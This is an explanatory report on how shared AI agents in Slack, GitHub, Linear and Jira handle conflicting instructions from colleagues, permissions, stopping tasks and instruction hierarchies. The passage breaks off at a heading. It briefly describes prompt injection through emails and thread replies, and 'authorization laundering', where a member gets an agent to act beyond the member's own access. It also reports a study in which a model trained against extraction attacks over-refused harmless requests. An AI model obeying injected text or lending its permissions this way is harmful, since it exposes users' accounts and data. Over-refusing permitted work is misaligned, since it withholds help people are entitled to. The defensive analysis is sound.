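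*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy developed at NVIDIA. The system gives each version of a job permission to publish its output, and withdraws that permission when a new version replaces it. In a replay of recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system let through no output from a replaced version. Blocking old output this way makes it more important to check who may replace a job. Without that check, Ben's message could reliably suppress Ana's report.

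Two messages that arrive almost together can have the same result. Suppose Ana asks the agent to sort the report by region, and a second later Ben asks it to sort by revenue. By default, Mastra handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The agent sorts the report by region and then re-sorts it by revenue, so Ben gets his way only because his message arrived second. A long queue can also favor later messages. OpenClaw's *Command queue* allows 20 waiting messages per conversation by default. When more arrive, it replaces the oldest with short summaries, so the earliest instructions lose detail first.

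An agent may never see an instruction posted in another thread. Mastra fetches earlier messages only from the current thread. According to OpenClaw's *Slack threads and sessions*, a new thread session starts with up to 20 of the thread's existing messages but without the surrounding channel's history. Anthropic says Claude Tag also runs each thread as a separate session, though a session can read the channel's history. If Chen posts "stop all data exports" in the main channel while the agent is working in Ana's thread, the agent may keep following the latest message in the thread. Claude can pass Chen's order to the job underway, but only if it notices the connection. After about 100 main messages have arrived in a channel since Claude last posted there, it stops reading them until someone mentions it.

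Even within one thread, a model may not see an early instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the software often supplies much less. If Ben first mentions a Mastra agent fifteen messages after Ana's request, the ten messages it fetches won't include hers, so the model follows Ben. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag supplies the thread's opening message along with earlier replies, so the model sees Ana's request if it opened the thread. It may not see a condition she added later, and Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical in long threads.

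Some instructions last too long. If Ana deletes a reply that Claude has already read, Claude receives no notice and keeps its copy, so she has to withdraw the request in a new message. Shared memory can preserve an instruction for weeks. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* says that a channel's memory belongs to the channel rather than to any individual, and that anyone in the channel can save, read or correct it. Ben could tell Claude to remember that customer reports leave out lost accounts, perhaps thinking only of his own report, and next month Ana's report would leave them out too. If she corrects the entry, her correction becomes the latest instruction for everyone, including Ben.

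Researchers have begun to test whether memory systems keep track of who wrote each message. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tie each question to the person asking it, because the same words can mean different things to different colleagues. They found that current systems lose much of a conversation's structure when storing it. *SpeakerMem-R1* tries to avoid this by keeping the original messages, labeled by speaker, alongside separate notes about each person and the group. The notes link to their source messages, so an agent built this way could trace the rule about lost accounts to Ben. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out that most tests in this area only measure recall, such as who said what or which value is current. An agent could answer both questions correctly about Ana's report and still treat Ben's later message as the one to follow.

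## Who may start, redirect or stop an agent in a shared chat channel?

An agent in a shared channel needs a rule for what each person may ask it to do, as well as a way to identify who wrote a message. In Claude Tag, Anthropic gives nearly everyone in the channel the same power over an ordinary channel task, whoever started it. When Claude uses one person's own accounts, only that person directs the work.

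### Starting and steering a task

By default, anyone in a channel that Claude has joined can start a task by typing "@Claude" and what they need in a message, even if they have no Claude account. Claude then works in a thread under the message, and anyone in the channel can steer it by replying there. Anthropic tells users that "a colleague's thread is yours to continue". In its example, Jordan asks for everything still open before a launch, then Sam tells Claude to include last week's vendor quotes, and Claude does.

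Sam's addition helped Jordan, and most replies probably help too. But the same permission lets colleagues change the approach, and Anthropic doesn't distinguish between adding to a colleague's task and cancelling it. If Ben replies "drop the report" in Ana's thread, no published rule gives his message less weight than hers. Unlike most tickets in a work tracker, a Slack thread has no field for the person in charge. Claude may check with Ana before dropping the report because she asked for it, but that depends on the model's judgment.

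When Claude posts in another channel, it adds a line such as "Sent by Claude in #team-eng on behalf of @jordan", which names the person who last addressed it in the original thread. If Ana asks for a report, Ben adds a question, and Claude then announces the result in a different channel, the line names Ben.

In public channels, a colleague who wants something different can type "!fork" and a request instead of taking over the thread. The command opens a new thread with the old one as background. Ben could get a version of the report without the lost accounts, while Ana's stayed as she wanted it. Anthropic recommends the command for discussions that outgrow their threads or belong with another team. It would also suit a change of scope, though a colleague might not think to use it for that.

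### Stopping a task

While Claude works in a channel thread, a Stop button appears at the bottom, and people other than the one who started the task can press it. Claude then halts, keeps the session and posts a line naming the person who stopped it. Anyone can mention Claude to make it continue. If Ben stopped a report that Ana had requested, Ana could resume it and Ben could stop it again, so the result depends on who acts last. Ana can, however, see from the posted line whom to talk to.

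Letting anyone in the channel stop an agent is easier to defend than letting anyone redirect it, because a mistaken stop usually only delays the work, while a mistaken redirection can produce finished work that nobody wanted. If Claude is about to send the wrong file to a customer, the first person to notice should be able to halt it. However, where an administrator lets Claude answer guests, such as outside contractors, with limited access, Anthropic allows them to make requests but not to stop, restart or mute a session.

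Two more commands can interrupt a colleague's task. "!restart" replaces the thread's session with a new one, which rereads the messages but loses everything else the old session held. "!mute" stops Claude from replying in the thread. According to Anthropic, anyone who could message Claude there can use either command. Selecting the thumbs-down button under a reply also mutes the thread, so a colleague who only means to rate an answer can silence Claude for Ana too. Claude starts replying again when someone mentions it with a new request.

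Editing a message doesn't withdraw it, and neither does deleting a reply. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, an edit didn't change what Claude had already received. Claude now gets a note showing the old and new wording, but an edit doesn't start a task or count as addressing Claude again, even if the writer adds "@Claude". If Ana changes "Friday" to "Monday" in her request, she should also post the change as a new reply.

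The message that opens the thread is an exception, because deleting it ends the session. Anything Claude has already posted or sent to another system stays there. Slack normally lets members delete only their own messages, so whoever opened the thread can end the task in a way that most colleagues can't. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant this as a privilege for the requester.

### Changing standing instructions and memory

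Some instructions also apply to later tasks. Anyone in a channel can change its memory, but the separate channel instructions outrank memory, and fewer people can edit them. Anthropic lets people in the channel edit these instructions if they also belong to the company's Claude organization, unless an administrator has blocked edits by members. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also appoint "channel managers", who can edit the instructions despite the block.

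A team could use these instructions to add a rule that Claude Tag lacks, such as that only Ana may cancel or postpone customer reports. An administrator would first have to stop members from editing the instructions, because otherwise Ben could rewrite the rule. The team would also need to add the rule before the work began, since a thread keeps the custom instructions it started with. Even then, the model would have to interpret the rule, and no software would enforce it.

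An instruction can also spread beyond its channel through Claude's memory. Claude can save workspace notes from a public channel, and it reads them in every channel of that workspace, including private ones. Anthropic intends these notes for conventions that apply across an organization. If Claude mistook Ben's preference about lost accounts for such a convention and saved it, the preference could affect reports in channels Ben has never joined. An owner of the company's Claude organization can edit or delete the notes, but someone has to trace the odd reports back to them first.

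As of July, any channel member could also create or disable the channel's scheduled jobs, according to a permissions table in Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. Any member could remove Claude from the channel too, unless a Slack administrator had restricted this.

### What administrators can restrict

Administrators mainly control who can address Claude, where it works and what it can reach. On the Enterprise plan, they can limit access to people with certain roles. In July, when someone without such a role replied in a colleague's thread, Claude saw only that a message had arrived. Anthropic has since changed this, and Claude can now read the text as context, marked as coming from someone who can't use Claude, but doesn't act on it. If that person writes "the customer has moved the meeting", Claude can use the information without taking instructions from them. Wei and colleagues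 recommend treating a bystander's claims of fact in much the same way.

However, this role restriction applies everywhere Claude works. Administrators can't give one channel its own list of people who may make requests, and Anthropic describes no setting that would let Ben request new work but stop him from cancelling Ana's. Administrators can write "allow rules", plain sentences that approve an action in advance, whoever asks for it. Anthropic's example approves deploying software to a test system from a particular channel.

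### When Claude uses one person's accounts

Since September 2026, Claude has also been able to use personal connectors in a channel. These link Claude to services such as a calendar or email through one person's account. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, only a limited number of organizations had the feature at first. Anthropic has since turned it on for every organization on its Team plan.

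Suppose Ana asks Claude to find half an hour in her calendar to go over the report. Claude shows her a prompt that only she can see, and uses her calendar if she agrees. Claude works with her permissions and under her name, and she can choose to approve each result before it reaches the channel. If Ben replies in the thread, Claude is meant to treat his message as information about the task. The table compares this with an ordinary channel task.

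| | Task using the channel's accounts | Task using Ana's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone in the channel | Ana, once she has agreed |
| Who can redirect it | Anyone who replies in the thread | Ana |
| Who can press Stop | Anyone in the channel except guests | Ana |
| What Claude can reach | Whatever administrators gave the channel | Whatever Ana can reach |
| Whose name goes on the work | Claude's | Ana's |

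There are two rules because replying in a colleague's thread can give someone extra access in only one of the two cases. In an ordinary task, Ben gains no access by steering Ana's thread, because he could ask Claude for the same thing in his own thread. But if Claude were using Ana's email, his reply might make it read her messages or send one in her name. Anthropic therefore treats his reply much like a web page that Claude reads during a task. Either could contain prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions for the model.

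Anthropic states that other people's requests can't use Ana's connectors. It makes a weaker promise about her task, saying only that it designed Claude not to let their messages redirect it. Software can enforce the limit on connectors, but resisting redirection depends on how the model interprets the thread, and Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude succeeds.

The stricter rule is meant to protect Ana's accounts, and it protects her authority over the report only as a side effect. She owns the report either way, but Ben can redirect it if Claude gets the data through the channel's database account, and he isn't supposed to be able to if Claude gets it through hers. The rule also excludes people with a better claim than Ben. If the export runs through Ana's connector, Chen's message "stop all data exports" counts only as information, even though Chen runs the department. Claude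 might well pause in response, but Chen wouldn't see a Stop button. An administrator could keep the database connector out of channels altogether, but that would be a slow way to stop one export.

### Whose permissions should a shared agent have?

In ordinary channel work, Claude Tag uses its own accounts and permissions instead of those of the person asking, an arrangement called agent identity. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app and queries a database through a service account, which belongs to a program, not a person. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Agents now carry out scheduled tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions would always be right. Because personal accounts aren't used, people in a shared channel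 also can't reach someone's private documents through the agent.

Anthropic concedes that this arrangement lets a member who can't open a code repository ask Claude to read it, as long as the channel has access. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering". It is an example of what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad permissions for someone who lacks them. In Borah's example, a product manager gets Claude to roll back a software release, which the manager couldn't do directly. Borah also points out that adding someone to a channel now grants them access, although people often join channels just to follow along. And because other systems record actions under Claude's account, an investigator has to match two sets of logs to find out who asked. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for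 AI agents, and reports no incident, but the central point doesn't depend on one.

Anthropic replies that administrators can limit Claude's access in each channel to what the least-privileged member already has, and on the Enterprise plan can decide who may use Claude at all. Limiting access this way would solve Borah's problem if administrators did it in every channel and updated the limits whenever someone joined. But it partly conflicts with other advice in the same article, which reports that the teams who get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start, because it can then combine information from several systems.

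In June, Anthropic announced two further controls. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The other would allow an action only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allowed it. Neither appears to have shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic still tells customers that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". *Release notes* up to November 12 list "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers, but no check on the requesting user in Claude Tag. Personal connectors resemble the first control because a user has to agree, but they let Claude use that user's access rather than expanding the channel's.

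Checking permissions would be straightforward if each task had one requester. Claude could then use only the systems that are available both in the channel and to that person. But suppose the channel gives Claude access to a code repository, a sales database and a finance system. Ana can use the repository and the database, while Ben can use the database and the finance system. If Ana starts a task and Ben replies with a change, the task has two requesters with different permissions.

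- If Claude goes by Ana's permissions because she started the task, Ben can get at the repository through her thread.
- If it goes by Ben's because he wrote last, it loses the repository halfway through the job and gains the finance system.
- If it needs both people's permissions, only the sales database is left, and each further participant can only shorten the list.

Anthropic hasn't said which of these it would choose. Checking each step against the permissions of whoever caused it would be more precise, but a step often follows from several people's messages. And no version of the check would stop Ben from telling Claude to drop Ana's report, because he doesn't need access to any system to do that.

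### Rules for other chat agents

OpenAI separates using an agent from configuring it more firmly than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes three levels of access. People with chat access can give the agent work, and editors can also change its instructions and publish new versions. Only the owner can connect it to a Slack channel, choose its editors or delete it. With chat access alone, Ben could ask for a demo but could not change the agent's standing instructions. Claude Tag would let him change them by default.

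If two editors change a workspace agent at once, the second to save sees a conflict message and must load the other's version before continuing. Ana and Ben get no such warning in a chat thread unless the model detects that their requests conflict. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover who may redirect or stop a run that a colleague started.

In ChatGPT, a workspace agent can use the account of whoever is running it. In Slack, it has to use shared connections because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause a run to authenticate each user. OpenAI recommends a service account, but the person who builds the agent can connect a personal account instead, and then everyone in the channel may be able to act through it. OpenAI warns builders about this and suggests limiting such agents to a trusted channel. By default, the agent also asks for approval before it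 sends, edits or deletes anything, though builders can turn this off. With Anthropic's personal connectors, by contrast, only the person who lends Claude a calendar can direct its use.

Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, follows the permissions of the person asking. Slack promises that it shows people only what they can already access, which would prevent a member from using it to read a closed repository. But people can also tag Slackbot into a channel, where colleagues with less access than the asker may see its answer. Borah raises this risk for Claude Tag too. For agents made by other companies, Slack keeps a list of sessions that people can filter by who started them. That record could support a rule that only the person who started a task may cancel it, but the list uses it only for searching.

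WorkOS, which sells a product for running such agents, has adopted narrower rules for its own. Its agents act only when someone mentions them by name, even though an agent will sometimes ignore a problem it could have solved. Under this rule, a remark from Ben to Ana about dropping the report would have no effect unless he addressed the agent. Inviting an agent into a channel also doesn't assign it any work, because the agent remains there for weeks after the request that prompted the invitation. If it treated membership as a standing assignment, it might act on a thread that everyone else considered closed. WorkOS offers no general rule about who can override whom, and advises each team to write its own into the agent's job description.

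## How do work-tracking tools decide who assigns and cancels an agent's tasks?

A work tracker keeps each task as a separate record, called an issue or a ticket, with fields for the person in charge, the status and the priority, and a history of who changed what. If Ben writes "drop the report" in a chat thread, the model has to interpret his message. In a tracker, he could remove the agent from Ana's ticket, and the software could check his permission before accepting the change. Authority can then depend on edit permissions rather than the wording of a message.

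In Jira, Atlassian's work tracker, only someone with the "Assign Issues" permission can assign a ticket to a person, according to Atlassian's *Unable to assign tickets to Jira Service Management agent*. An administrator could therefore let Ben file tickets but not reassign Ana's, a distinction that Claude Tag doesn't offer. Atlassian doesn't say whether the same permission governs adding an AI agent to a ticket.

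Linear, a tracker popular with software teams, relies more on its record of changes. Linear's *Assign and delegate issues* explains how to change or remove the agent on an issue at any time, but mentions no rule that only the person in charge can do this. If Ben removed the agent from Ana's issue, the history would show that he did it, so Ana would know whom to ask, but only after the change had been made.

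### Who can assign and redirect the agent

The table compares GitHub's Copilot cloud agent with the agents that teams use in Linear and Jira. GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and its agent can deliver work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people review before merging them into the main version. "Unstated" means that the company's guides to working with the agent contain no rule.

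| | GitHub | Linear | Jira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give the agent a task | People with a paid Copilot plan and write access to the code | People with access to a team the agent works in | Whoever adds the agent to a ticket or moves a ticket to a stage that triggers it; permission needed unstated |
| Whose comments it acts on | People with write access who mention it in an open pull request | People with access to the agent's teams | Only the person who added or triggered it can direct it, but it may read other comments |
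| Who can stop it | There is a stop button; whether colleagues can use it is unstated | Users can send a stop request; which users is unstated | Unstated |
| What a change of priority does | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Which human stays responsible | The user, for reviewing the output | The assignee | Unstated |

In all three systems, the agent starts work as soon as it is assigned a ticket, regardless of the ticket's place in a list. If Ben marked his demo "urgent" and Ana's report "low", an agent already working on both might carry on as before. To put one task first, the team would have to delay assigning the other or stop it.

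When someone assigns a GitHub issue to Copilot, it receives the title, the description and the existing comments. GitHub warns that it won't see comments added later. This prevents Ben from redirecting the work by commenting on the issue, but it also prevents Ana from doing so, and she may not realize that the agent never received her correction. She has to put it in the pull request instead.

On a pull request, Copilot responds only when someone with write access mentions it by name. GitHub introduced this rule after feedback from users. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), people can now leave notes without the agent treating them as commands, and the person who delegated the task gets "the final say on what changes are implemented". That person does have the final say over people without write access, but Ben probably has write access too, so he can redirect Ana's pull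 request as easily as she can. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, people can't steer a session that a colleague has only shared with them, but Ben can get around this by mentioning Copilot in a comment on the pull request.

Jira has the strictest rule about who can direct the agent. According to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*, only the person who added the agent to the ticket or triggered it by moving the ticket can interact with it directly. Ben can't give new orders to an agent that Ana added. But the agent may use the ticket's comments as background, so his comment "leave out the accounts we lost" could still influence the report. The agent's output also stays private until Ana shares it. Chen could see that an agent was working on the ticket, but not that it was preparing an export.

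If a team has attached an agent to the "In progress" column of its board, anyone who drags a ticket there starts the agent and becomes the person who can direct it. For example, if Ben moves Ana's ticket there while tidying the board, he could unintentionally end up in charge of the agent working on it.

Linear gives agents more help in working out who said what. In the example in Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction*, the agent gets the issue's description and its comments, each with the author's name. Linear marks the thread in which someone called the agent as the "primary directive" and keeps the other threads separate. This is better than one undivided stream, but the example text includes neither the assignee nor the priority. The agent could tell who had called it, but it would have to look up the assignee to find out who was responsible for the issue.

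The rules can also differ between tools for the same agent. Since July 2026, teams that call Copilot from Linear have been able to redirect it while it works by mentioning it in a Linear comment, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026). The same comment on a GitHub issue would have no effect once Copilot had the task, so Ana needs to remember where she started the work.

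### Assignee and delegate

Linear separates the assignee, a person who is responsible for an issue, from the delegate, an agent that works on it. When Ana delegates her report, her name stays in the assignee field and the agent's appears beside it. The issue stays in her list of work, and Linear notifies her of updates.

Linear introduced the split because giving a task to an agent doesn't transfer responsibility the way giving it to a colleague does. Before that, according to Senthil Nathan in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, an agent might have dozens of issues and it was unclear who was behind them, so people who disagreed with its work didn't know whom to talk to. Linear had considered putting the agent's part in a sub-issue, but a sub-issue has its own owner and status, and the company wanted a closer link between the person and the agent.

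*Delegate*, part of GitHub's Primer design guide, defines "delegate" differently, as to "hand off responsibility", and describes the person delegating as giving up control while the work runs. Yet GitHub's *Application card* makes users responsible for checking what the agent produces. GitHub also lists whoever started the task as co-author of the agent's changes, which identifies the requester, who may not be the task owner.

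Atlassian's approach is less clear. *Collaborate with your Rovo agent on work items* describes adding the agent to the assignee field, while the company's guide to Jira describes a separate Agents button. In *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate*, Atlassian promises that people will know which agent is "responsible" for a task, but Ben would still need to find a person if he objected to the result.

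Linear's split establishes who is accountable for an issue more clearly than who controls the agent's work. Any teammate with access to the code can direct Linear's own coding agent, so Ana may be accountable for a result that Ben influenced. She may not have chosen to use an agent, because a team can write a rule that names an assignee and delegates an issue to an agent as soon as the issue arrives. If the team wants Ana's decision to override Ben's, it needs another rule that gives the assignee that right.

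### Sponsors and owners of the agent itself

Each task's assignee is responsible for that task, but someone also has to be responsible for the agent across all its tasks, and some account management systems require a named person in that role. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities, distinguishes a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and continued use, from an owner, who manages its technical settings.

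A sponsor is most useful when a problem affects many tickets at once. If an agent were exporting customer data for several teams after Chen's order, reaching one sponsor would be quicker than reaching every assignee. The sponsor would be less help with a dispute between Ana and Ben. Being accountable for an agent doesn't give the sponsor ownership of its work, and the sponsor of an agent that serves a whole company may never have heard of the report.

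An agent in an Atlassian automation can let one person use another's access, as an OpenAI agent in Slack can when its builder connects a personal account. Atlassian confirms in *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* that such an agent always uses the permissions of the "connection user", whoever triggers it. If the connection used Chen's account, Ben could start work with Chen's access by filing a ticket. Atlassian plans to give agents separate accounts with their own permissions.

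### Following one cancellation

Suppose Ana assigns Copilot a GitHub issue asking it to add customers' renewal dates to her script-generated report. She later learns that nobody needs them. If she comments "please cancel this" on the issue, nothing happens, because Copilot no longer reads the issue's comments.

She has to open the session and press "Stop session". This ends the run but keeps any changes Copilot has already saved to GitHub. Those changes don't affect the report yet, because Copilot works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and can't write directly to the main version. But any pull request it has opened stays open, and a colleague who doesn't know about the cancellation could restart Copilot by mentioning it there. Ana should close the pull request as well, since Copilot ignores new mentions once a pull request is closed or merged.

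If she had delegated the task in Linear, she could send a stop request. Linear's *Signals* requires the agent to take no further action once it receives the request, then confirm that it has stopped and report its current state. The agent's developer has to implement this behavior. She could also choose "No agent" in the assignment menu, but Linear doesn't say whether that ends work already underway, so it would be safer to send the stop request first and wait for confirmation. Under Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*, the agent should resume only after "a clear signal to do so", but Linear doesn't specify who may give it.

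If Ana forgets to close the pull request, a reviewer may still let the unwanted change through. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, where a project requires approvals, Ana's doesn't count for work she asked Copilot to do, so someone else must approve it. That person's review is a good check on the code but a weak check on whether anyone still wants the change. Ben could test the new column, find that it works and approve it without knowing Ana had cancelled the request.

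Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's reviews count as approvals. The setting is off by default, and new changes cancel an earlier approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve pull requests it wrote. If it may, a project that requires only one approval could lose the second person's check.

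Once someone has merged the change, stopping the agent is too late. Ana needs a new task to reverse it, with its own pull request and review. The merge may also have started other work, because Linear's *Automations* can run when someone merges a pull request. One of Linear's examples drafts text for customers after an issue closes. An automation can't edit or delete its Slack messages, so if one has announced the new column there, Ana has to post a correction. Deleting the automation would stop any run still in progress, but colleagues may already have read the message.

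### Two valid tickets

The checks described so far establish whether a person may give the agent a particular task, but they don't detect conflicts between tasks. Ana could file a ticket for a report on every customer, including former ones, while Ben files one to remove former customers from all customer reports. Both have permission, and each ticket names a responsible person. Two copies of the agent could complete the tasks correctly, and the report's contents could then depend on which change reached the main version last.

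If both pull requests change the same lines of code, GitHub reports a merge conflict, which may reveal the clash. Ana or Ben can then press "Fix with Copilot". The agent combines the two versions, checks that the code still passes its tests and asks the person who pressed the button for a review. It has then chosen between two colleagues' wishes while appearing to fix a technical problem, and the colleague who didn't press the button may never hear of it. If the changes are in different files, there may be no merge conflict to warn anyone.

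One remedy is to give one person authority over the whole subject. Langfuse, a company that uses Linear, makes "feature owners" responsible for sorting incoming tickets. They can merge a ticket with an existing one, accept it, send it elsewhere or close it, and they normally decide within one working day. An owner of customer reports would have a good chance of noticing that Ana and Ben wanted opposite things. But if an automation delegates tickets as soon as they arrive, the agent may finish a ticket before the owner has seen it.

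Chen's order to "stop all data exports" is harder to record because it applies to many tickets. Linear lets a company write standing guidance for agents across a workspace or for one team, but *Agent platform* gives team guidance priority when both exist. If Chen's order went into the workspace guidance and Ana's team had a rule to refresh customer data before every report, the team's rule would prevail. This order makes sense for coding conventions but is dangerous for an emergency stop. Removing the agent's access to the export tool would stop exports more reliably than written guidance.

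The order may also never reach the tracker if Chen posts it in Slack, because the tickets don't change unless a person or a connected agent updates them. Linear's automations can start work when someone posts a new message in a chosen channel, but thread replies and message edits don't trigger them. A request from Ana could therefore start an agent, but her reply a minute later, "never mind, Ben has done it", might not stop it, and she would still have to cancel the work in Linear.

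## What do AI developers tell their models to do when instructions conflict?

A tracker can check whether Ben may edit Ana's ticket, but when the two give the model conflicting instructions, the model has to choose between them. Developers usually train models to make such choices using an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that determines which instruction to follow. OpenAI researchers developed it as a defense against attackers, which helps explain why it does little to resolve conflicts between colleagues.

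### A ranking meant to stop attackers

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts with an assistant that reads a user's email. One email proposes a meeting at ten and then tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The assistant obeys because it gives a stranger's text the same weight as a request from its user. The paper compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine.

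Their remedy was to rank the parts of the model's input. The system message, which the application's developer writes, comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools, such as web pages and emails. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and "misaligned" if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell a car for $1. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on without it, and refuse if it can't.

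To teach this, the researchers needed thousands of conflicts with known right answers, and they generated them in two ways:

- For aligned instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers place the pieces at different levels and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
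- For misaligned instructions, they pair a rule in the system message, such as never giving legal advice, with a user message that tries to trick the model into breaking it. They then train the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the user's message.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of example and compared it with a version that had seen neither. Resistance to attacks meant to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training data improved by up to 34%. But the trained model also refused harmless requests that looked like attacks more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but later work builds on this ranking.

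Wallace and colleagues identify up to three parties in a typical product: the developer, the main user, and outsiders whose text arrives through tools. Ana and Ben would both count as the main user. The software marks where each kind of message begins, so the model can tell how the three parties rank without judging anyone's claims. But it doesn't mark which words are Ana's and which are Ben's when both arrive in the user slot.

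The second kind of example also requires someone to decide beforehand which instruction should lose, which is exactly what Ana and Ben dispute. Even when the answer is clear, a model that serves a team shouldn't learn to ignore the losing instruction. Suppose Ben writes "drop the report, the customer has left us". The agent should probably keep working for Ana, but it should also pass on his news to her and tell him that it hasn't dropped the report. A model that behaved as if it had never seen his message wouldn't tell either of them.

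### Two messages with equal authority

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which the model can set aside if the context suggests it. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some.

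OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company ranks instructions by source. If OpenAI trained models to choose between instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This ranking therefore divides control among OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and the people who use them, but not among the employees of a single business.

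Under the 2025 edition, an instruction no longer applies once a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. This principle goes back at least to the February 2025 edition. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes that edition's tie-breakers as "Explicit > Implicit, then Later > Earlier".

This is sensible when one person changes her mind. Suppose instead that Ana asks for a report, Ben later writes "drop the report, prepare a demo", and the model applies the rule literally:

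1. It collects the instructions that might apply, which are Ana's request for the report and Ben's order to drop it and prepare a demo.
2. It gives both the authority of a user, because both arrived in user messages.
3. It looks for a conflict with a higher level and finds none.
4. It discards Ana's request, because Ben's message is later and contradicts it.

The rule now lets the latest colleague's instruction override earlier ones, even though Ben had no right to cancel the report. Chen's orders are just as easy to override, because the user level doesn't distinguish colleagues by rank.

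OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since October 2025, most recently on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the latest edition organizes the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The section on this value contains an updated chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an older one and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The preference for later messages has therefore probably survived, though such a general judgment can't confirm it.

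### Rules that could protect Ana

The rest of the 2025 edition gives a model reasons not to apply the tie-breaker so mechanically. OpenAI asks models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and to consider the likely wishes of others with a stake in the result. If an instruction's source is unclear, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. Ana has a stake in her report, so a capable model might well check with her before dropping it.

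A rule about longer tasks would help Ana more. Before an agent books a trip or changes a company's software, it should agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. It must then keep to that scope unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. If Ana and the agent have agreed that the report will cover every customer, Ben can't remove the lost accounts on his own under a literal reading of the rule, because he is not the original user.

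This rule favors the first person to speak, while the tie-breaker favors the last. They rarely conflict when there is only one user, because the same person sends both the original request and the later message. With two users, the model has to decide whether Ben's message is a newer instruction or an unapproved change of scope. The scope rule has no clear priority, because OpenAI makes it subject to the chain of command, which includes the tie-breaker. A casual request in a chat channel may also never lead to an agreed scope, and then only the tie-breaker applies.

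The tie-breaker is different at the top level, where the model should default to doing nothing when two root-level principles conflict. Applied to colleagues' conflicting instructions, this would be like pausing all work until someone answers.

The 2025 tie-breaker compares an earlier message with a later one, but software that serializes a whole thread into the user slot produces only one message. The rule doesn't strictly cover Ana's and Ben's lines within that message, although a model would probably treat the lower line as the later one. If the software formats each colleague's words as a quotation, a strict reading gives none of them any authority, because quoted text has none by default. A sensible model wouldn't take the rule that far, but formatting that colleagues never see can still affect the outcome.

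Under OpenAI's rules, the most reliable way to settle such a conflict is a developer message. If the person who sets up the agent writes "only Ana may cancel or change customer reports", Ben's order conflicts with a higher-level instruction and the model should decline it, however late it arrives. But the Model Spec partly describes behavior OpenAI is still working toward. OpenAI usually writes it for zero to three months ahead and acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match it.

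### What Anthropic tells Claude about several users

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but Anthropic stresses that the order isn't strict. For instance, operators can't remove certain user protections.

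The constitution also covers conversations with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritize them and how much authority each one has, and Claude should generally adjust to this. Users can then have authority in some areas and not in others. In Anthropic's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of its resources. Anthropic compares these norms to those of a complex human organization.

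This is close to Taylor's idea of one boss for each subject. Suppose the operator tells Claude that Ana decides about customer reports and Chen decides about access to data. Ben can then ask for a demo but can't drop the report, and Chen can stop the export without cancelling the report. As with Taylor's bosses, Ana's and Chen's decisions can still conflict when the report needs fresh data.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches are more similar in practice than they look. A business that builds on an OpenAI model can write the same division of authority into its developer message, and OpenAI's general rule that developers outrank users means the model should rank it above anything Ben writes. Anthropic describes the arrangement directly, which should make it easier for Claude to recognize a short note such as "Chen handles data access" as giving Chen authority in that area.

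The approaches differ more when nobody has written such a note. Colleagues can predict the result of OpenAI's tie-breaker, but it is wrong whenever the later speaker has no say over the work. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment. Claude may notice that the report is Ana's and ask her, which would be better, but it may also treat two similar disputes differently.

Either way, someone outside the conversation has to tell the model who decides what. In Claude Tag, the obvious place to do this is the channel instructions, which many members can edit by default.

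### Twelve levels in place of three

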